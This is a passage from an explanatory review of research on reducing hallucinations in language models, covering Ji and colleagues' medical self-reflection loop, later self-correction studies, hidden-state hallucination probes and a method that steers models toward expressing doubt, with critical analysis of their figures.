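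The CTRLEval score improves in eighteen of the twenty cases. Both exceptions are on MASH-QA, where it falls from −1.66 to −1.84 for Alpaca-LoRA and from −2.12 to −2.14 for ChatGPT. Ji and colleagues nonetheless say their method is superior on both overlap and hallucination measures across all five datasets.

Alpaca-LoRA's direct answers have identical Med-NLI scores on MEDIQA2019 and MASH-QA, to four decimal places, at both sample level (.7226) and sentence level (.6492). This looks like a copying error, and the MEDIQA2019 figure is probably the wrong one. All the other sample-level scores on that dataset are multiples of 1/150, as expected from 150 questions, but .7226 is not.

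Robin-medical's results are a reason to be cautious about Med-NLI. Ji and colleagues dropped the model from the loop experiments because its answers were so poor. When asked who can get eczema, it listed multiple-choice options and picked one. Yet its direct answers had the highest sentence-level Med-NLI scores of any system on MEDIQA2019 (.7414) and LiveMedQA2017 (.6827), including the other models using the loop.

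The reference answers are imperfect too. Outside PubMedQA, annotators copied them from websites, and some fit their questions badly. For a question about whether 5 mg tablets of the migraine drug zolmitriptan contain gluten, the reference begins by describing the tablets' strengths and colours. A direct answer about gluten might not match it.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure and repeated the PubMedQA test. These are the Med-NLI scores, with direct answers added for comparison:

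| Version | Vicuna, sample | Vicuna, sentence | ChatGPT, sample | ChatGPT, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | .4684 | .5919 | .5850 | .4199 |
| Background knowledge, no refinement | .4520 | .5799 | .5180 | .5942 |
| Refinement, general instruction | .4940 | .6276 | .5520 | .6373 |
| Refinement, no numerical score | .6320 | .5915 | .6708 | .5989 |
| Complete loop | .6380 | .6326 | .6824 | .6598 |

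At sample level, both models did worse when they wrote background knowledge without refining it than when they answered directly. An unchecked paragraph may contain a mistake that the model then builds on. At sentence level, Vicuna did slightly worse with the unrefined knowledge and ChatGPT did much better.

The wording of the refinement prompt mattered a great deal. When ChatGPT was prompted only to refine the text, with no mention of factuality or consistency, its sample-level score stayed below that of its direct answers. Leaving the numerical score out of the prompt made little difference at sample level but lowered the sentence-level scores more.

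Ji and colleagues did not remove the three loops one at a time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. If the answering loop rarely triggered a revision, most of the benefit presumably came from refining the background knowledge and from starting again when an answer did not seem to address the question.

### Human ratings

For the human evaluation, Ji and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 PubMedQA answers per condition. They recruited the raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and required at least 5,000 approved tasks but no medical training. Raters checked facts against the context in the dataset, Wikipedia text on medical terms and WikiDoc, a medical encyclopedia. Agreement among the raters was high.

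They judged relevance for whole answers and factuality for single sentences. A sentence counted as fact-inconsistent if it contradicted the sources or if the sources could not verify it, so the category includes both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. "Generic" sentences made no claim to check. The figures, from Ji and colleagues, are percentages:

| Verdict | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, loop | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, loop |
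|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-inconsistent answers | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Tangential answers | 6.04 | 2.00 | 18.00 | 17.33 |
| Fact-inconsistent sentences | 8.69 | 7.38 | 8.06 | 6.33 |
| Fact-consistent sentences | 78.07 | 76.96 | 65.62 | 77.80 |
| Generic sentences | 13.24 | 15.66 | 25.32 | 15.87 |

The improvements are much smaller than the Med-NLI scores suggest. The share of fact-inconsistent sentences fell by 1.31 percentage points for Vicuna and 1.73 for ChatGPT. Vicuna's share of fact-consistent sentences also fell, because more of its sentences were generic. Among sentences that made a claim, the error rate fell from about 10.0% to 8.8% for Vicuna and from 10.9% to 7.5% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's result is more encouraging, since it made more checkable claims and got fewer of them wrong. However, the three sentence percentages for ChatGPT's direct answers add up to 99, so at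 least one is probably misprinted.

With three ratings for each of 50 answers, ChatGPT's drop in tangential answers is a change from 27 to 26 ratings out of 150. Vicuna's drop is larger, from about nine ratings to three, but if the three raters agreed on each answer, that would be a change from only three answers to one. Ji and colleagues report no significance test for any of these differences.

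### Limits of the comparison

CTRLEval is a poor measure of the loop because the program uses it both to decide when to revise an answer and to evaluate the final result. A system that revises until a score is high enough will tend to do well on that score. This circularity may matter little if such revisions were rare, but then the higher CTRLEval scores are also weak evidence about the effect of the answering loop.

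The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Ji and colleagues compared the loop, which may generate many texts for one question, with a single direct answer. They did not give the baseline equal computation, for example by generating several answers and choosing the one with the best score, so some of the improvement may come from more attempts. They also did not compare the loop with a system that retrieves medical texts, which is the obvious alternative for a hospital or a health website.

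The raters' lack of medical training matters most for questions like the one about carbon dioxide in newborns, where the right answer depends on a range of readings. A lay rater can check whether a sentence agrees with a reference text but may not notice that an answer omits a condition a doctor would need.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They describe the method as in its early stages and "not yet ready for direct real-world deployment", and they intend medical question-answering systems to support professional judgement, not replace it. The loop has no source outside the model against which to check the background paragraph, and they suggest combining it with retrieval, which would provide one.

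## Can a model judge what it knows? Outside tests and the group's later methods

The self-reflection loop works only if some part of it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In the 2023 version, automatic scores triggered revisions, which the model then wrote. Other researchers have since tested self-correction, mostly with simpler procedures, and their results have been mixed. Fung's group has moved from prompting models to reading their internal states.

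### Outside tests of self-correction

Early studies found little benefit unless reliable feedback came from outside the model. Jie Huang and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), after prompting models to review their answers to reasoning problems. Their prompts had no numerical scores like those in Fung's loop. Ryo Kamoi and colleagues came to much the same view in a 2024 survey of the field, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

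Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) obtained a more favourable result in *HaluEval-Wild*. They collected 500 difficult requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, keeping only those on which Alpaca, a weak model, hallucinated. They cite Fung's loop as an example of self-reflection, but their own version simply told the model to correct any hallucinations. Hallucination rates generally fell, and fell further when the prompt described the kind of error that such a request tends to cause. The researchers supplied that description, having already sorted the requests by type. GPT-4 judged the answers and counted admissions of inability as free of hallucination, so some of the improvement may come from models declining to answer.

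In medicine, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions. The model reasoned step by step and chose an option. A second prompt then told the same model to review its reasoning for factual and logical errors. If it reported an error, it gave new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds. Unlike Fung's loop, this procedure has no separate scorer, so the model's own verdict determines when it stops. The figures are percentages of correct answers before and after reflection:

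| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.80 → 88.80 | 74.80 → 76.00 |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.39 → 90.57 | 79.10 → 79.10 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.80 → 69.00 | 71.60 → 69.60 |

These changes are small enough to be chance. GPT-4o, for example, got only nine fewer of the 500 PubMedQA questions right. It is more telling that GPT-4o, reviewing its own first answers, approved more than 85% of them on every test. On PubMedQA about 29% of those answers were wrong, so it must have approved wrong answers to at least 14% of the questions, which is nearly half of its errors.

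The result suggests that a model's approval of its own medical reasoning is weak evidence that the reasoning is right. But multiple-choice accuracy can't establish whether Fung's loop works, because a revision can remove a false sentence from a paragraph without changing the paragraph's conclusion.

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, had more success with questions about hospital patients. The model receives the patient's discharge summaries, so unlike in Fung's loop, it can check its answer against a source. The model looks for the most important error in its first answer. If it finds one, the program retrieves an example from a similar case, and the model writes a new answer. A last check keeps the original answer if the revision looks worse.

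| Model | Direct answer (% correct) | With self-critique (% correct) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9 | 85.9 | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1 | 94.1 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | 92.8 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 98.0 | 0.07 |

Three of the five gains are statistically significant. Retrieved examples without self-critique helped little or not at all. BioMistral, the only model in the group with extra medical training, often could not follow the instruction to find its own mistake and produced unrelated biomedical text instead. Long records also filled most of its context window.

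Qwen3-8B's direct answers give a 2026 measurement of hallucination in medical answers, though for a small open model, not one of the leading systems. Its error rate was 3.7%, counting every wrong answer as a hallucination, as Liao and colleagues do, even if the fault was an omission. That figure includes a correction for mistakes by GPT-4o, which graded the answers:

true accuracy = (share accepted − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

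In a sample that medical students had checked, GPT-4o accepted 95.4% of right answers and 15.4% of wrong ones. The corrected accuracy of 96.3% implies that GPT-4o accepted about 92.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers, which would put the uncorrected error rate at 7.6%. The correction halves that rate to 3.7%, but the 15.4% comes from only 13 wrong answers, two of which GPT-4o accepted, so the true error rate could easily be either figure.

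### Predicting hallucination before the answer

Instead of having a model review a finished answer, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, trained a probe to predict whether the answer would contain a hallucination before the model had written any of it. The main model was Llama 2-7B. As it processes a question, each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. The probe takes the hidden state of the question's last token, x, and computes

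H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x)))

Here "up", "gate" and "down" are layers of trained weights. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive, so the gate controls how much each part of the input contributes. The output H is the estimated risk.

To get examples of good and bad answers for training the probe, the researchers had Llama 2 answer questions from more than 700 datasets covering 15 kinds of task. Without checking any labels by hand, they labeled the answers using three automatic measures: a classifier that checks whether an answer follows from the reference, a measure of word overlap, and QuestEval, which the RHO study also used. An answer counted as good if the classifier found that it followed from the reference and both other scores were above their medians. It counted as hallucinated if the classifier found that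 it did not follow and both other scores were below their medians.

The probe's average accuracy was 84.32%, with 82.55% for question answering, 74.22% for dialogue and 96.00% for converting numbers, the easiest task. It took 0.05 seconds per question, compared with 3.37 seconds to generate an answer, so a chatbot could use it to decide when to look something up. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the labelling rule assigns no label when the measures disagree, and the test may therefore have left out many of the hardest cases.

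The probe also transfers poorly between tasks. After training on question answering, it was right 65.10% of the time on translation. After training on translation, it was right only 37.50% of the time on question answering, which is worse than chance. It did better on unfamiliar datasets within the same task, at 73.32% for question answering and 73.81% for translation.

Ji and colleagues also used the hidden states of a different model, Mistral-7B, to predict Llama 2's hallucinations. Accuracy fell only from 82.55% to 81.00% on question answering and from 74.22% to 72.55% on dialogue. The researchers stress that a model's own states work best. But since the difference is so small, much of the probe's signal probably reflects how hard the question is for models in general, and only a little reflects what Llama 2 in particular has learned.

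The researchers also asked Llama 2 whether it could answer each question accurately, yes or no. It nearly always answered yes, even when they included example questions with the correct verdicts. Its hidden states therefore contained information about likely errors that its verdicts did not reflect. This is a problem for self-reflection methods that rely on the model's stated verdicts, like the one Zhan and colleagues tested. It is less of a problem for Fung's 2023 loop, which relied on scores, although these had their own weaknesses.

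### Matching the wording to the uncertainty

A probe can warn of an error but leaves the answer unchanged. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with Meta, presents a four-step method for making a model express more doubt when its answers vary.

**Measuring semantic uncertainty.** The model answers the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. Another model groups answers with the same meaning. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

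SE = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

One question asked when McDonald's had sold a million burgers. The ten answers fell into groups of four, three, one, one and one:

SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. Dividing by this maximum gives a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.62. The grouping is imperfect because the group of three includes answers giving both 1954 and 1955.

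Verbal uncertainty is 1 minus the probability that a listener would give to the claim after hearing the answer. "Bournemouth" expresses less doubt than "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". In practice, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, scores how decisive each answer sounds. "I don't know" gets the lowest score for decisiveness and so has the highest verbal uncertainty.

**Finding the direction.** The researchers collected questions that the model answered with great doubt and others that it answered with almost none. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states for each set and subtracted one average from the other:

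difference = mean(hidden states, doubtful) − mean(hidden states, confident)

They then scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction, r. For example, in two dimensions, averages of (4, 5) and (1, 1) would differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so r would be (0.6, 0.8). Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

Adding the direction r to the hidden states made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. This held for all three models in that experiment, though the effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5. Directions computed from different question sets were similar, and one from the TriviaQA question set worked on two others.

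**Adjusting the answer.** When a detector flags a likely hallucination, the program adds r to the hidden states of all tokens in proportion to the gap between semantic uncertainty (SU) and verbal uncertainty (VU):

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × r

α = clip(SU − VU, 0, max)

The clip function replaces negative values with 0 and values above the cap with the cap. If SU is 0.8 and VU is 0.2, the gap is 0.6. Llama-3.1-8B has a cap of 1.0, so α is 0.6. In the two-dimensional example, the program would add (0.36, 0.48). Mistral-7B's cap of 0.4 would reduce α to 0.4. If the two uncertainties were reversed, the gap would be −0.6 and α would be 0. Because α can't be negative, the method never makes an answer sound more confident.

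The cap is 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.0 for Llama-3.1-70B. Both uncertainties lie between 0 and 1, so the gap between them cannot exceed 1 and these caps would never apply. The printed formula may leave out a scaling factor.

The detector combines semantic and verbal uncertainty. Its AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding verbal uncertainty to semantic uncertainty raised AUROC from 79.21% to 79.71% on TriviaQA and from 71.16% to 75.66% on PopQA. Refusals count as acceptable and have high verbal uncertainty, so the detector may gain partly by recognising refusals. PopQA, where the gain was larger, also had far more refusals.

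### What the adjustment achieves

The researchers tested the method on short factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. A hallucination here is a wrong answer that is not a refusal, and a confident hallucination is one that also expresses little doubt. These are average percentages before and after the adjustment:

| Model | Confident hallucinations | All hallucinations | Correct answers | Refusals |
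|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident hallucinations fell by about 30% on average, but none of the models gave more correct answers. The method changes how an answer is worded, or whether the model answers at all, but it cannot supply a missing fact. Ji and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations section.

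For Llama-3.1-8B, confident hallucinations fell by 10.1 percentage points. About 6.7 of these points match the drop in all hallucinations, as the model replaced wrong answers with refusals. The other 3.4 points are wrong answers that the model still gave, but with more doubt. The researchers contrast their approach with methods that make a model decline to answer, yet about two-thirds of the improvement comes from declining. The model also lost roughly one correct answer for every three wrong ones it withheld.

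One lost answer was about the winner of the 2013 Grand National. The sample answers printed in the paper all name the right horse, Auroras Encore, but differ on the jockey and the winning time. Because semantic entropy measures variation in the whole answer, including details the user didn't ask for, these differences raised it to 1.83, or about 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. After the adjustment, the model replied that it could not provide the winner.

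To test whether the direction mattered, the researchers replaced r with random vectors of comparable strength. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident hallucinations fell from 32.4% to about 28.0% with random vectors and to 22.3% with r, so random vectors produced more than 40% of the effect. On TriviaQA the difference was slight, at 20.1% with random vectors and 19.0% with r.

Computing semantic entropy also takes a lot of compute, because it requires ten extra answers and another model to group them. Probes can instead estimate both uncertainties from the question's hidden state. With these estimates, confident hallucinations averaged 26.8%, so using probes kept only a little over half of the improvement.

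Neither version can handle errors the model makes consistently. When asked to divide a third by a half, Llama-3.1 treated "a third" as 3 and answered 6. Its ten sampled answers all fell into one group, so the semantic entropy was 0, which gave the method no basis for adding doubt.

### Evidence from 2026

Later studies support the idea that models carry information about their accuracy that their wording does not express. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes models' stated uncertainty as often overconfident. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one direction in a model's hidden states that tracks how often its answers are right, with a correlation of 0.80, and another that tracks its stated confidence. The two directions are almost at right angles, so a model's position along one reveals very little about its position along the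 other. This fits the modest results above, since pushing a model towards doubt changes its tone without improving its knowledge.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which cites the 2025 method, traces inflated confidence to a circuit, a small group of connected components inside the model. Intervening on that circuit, rather than on a single direction, also brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy.

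Kim, Gal and colleagues ran the most direct test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), re-evaluating 14 methods, including the 2025 one, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B. They rephrased each question up to 30 times and varied the instructions and the randomness. They called the original error a semantic illusion if any version produced the right answer, and a confabulation if every version produced a wrong answer without expressing doubt. If no version was right but at least one expressed doubt, they classed the case as expressed uncertainty rather than hallucination.

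Methods that use verbal uncertainty were the best at detecting expressed uncertainty but the worst at detecting confabulations, where methods that read internal states did better. The verbal group contains only Fung's 2025 method and one other, and Kim and colleagues average the results within each group, so the figures do not isolate her method's performance. They also asked the methods' developers to run the experiments, which helps ensure correct use but makes the test less independent.

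In the same study, a much simpler intervention, an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, reduced confabulations from 36% of errors to 4%, and most of them became expressed uncertainty. A single doubtful reply among the many versions was enough to change the label, so the effect would be smaller in ordinary use. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, which makes it a natural baseline for any method that steers hidden states.

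The seven detectors that use some form of uncertainty missed an average of 50.4% of the remaining confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected confabulations at a meaningful rate, about 20%.
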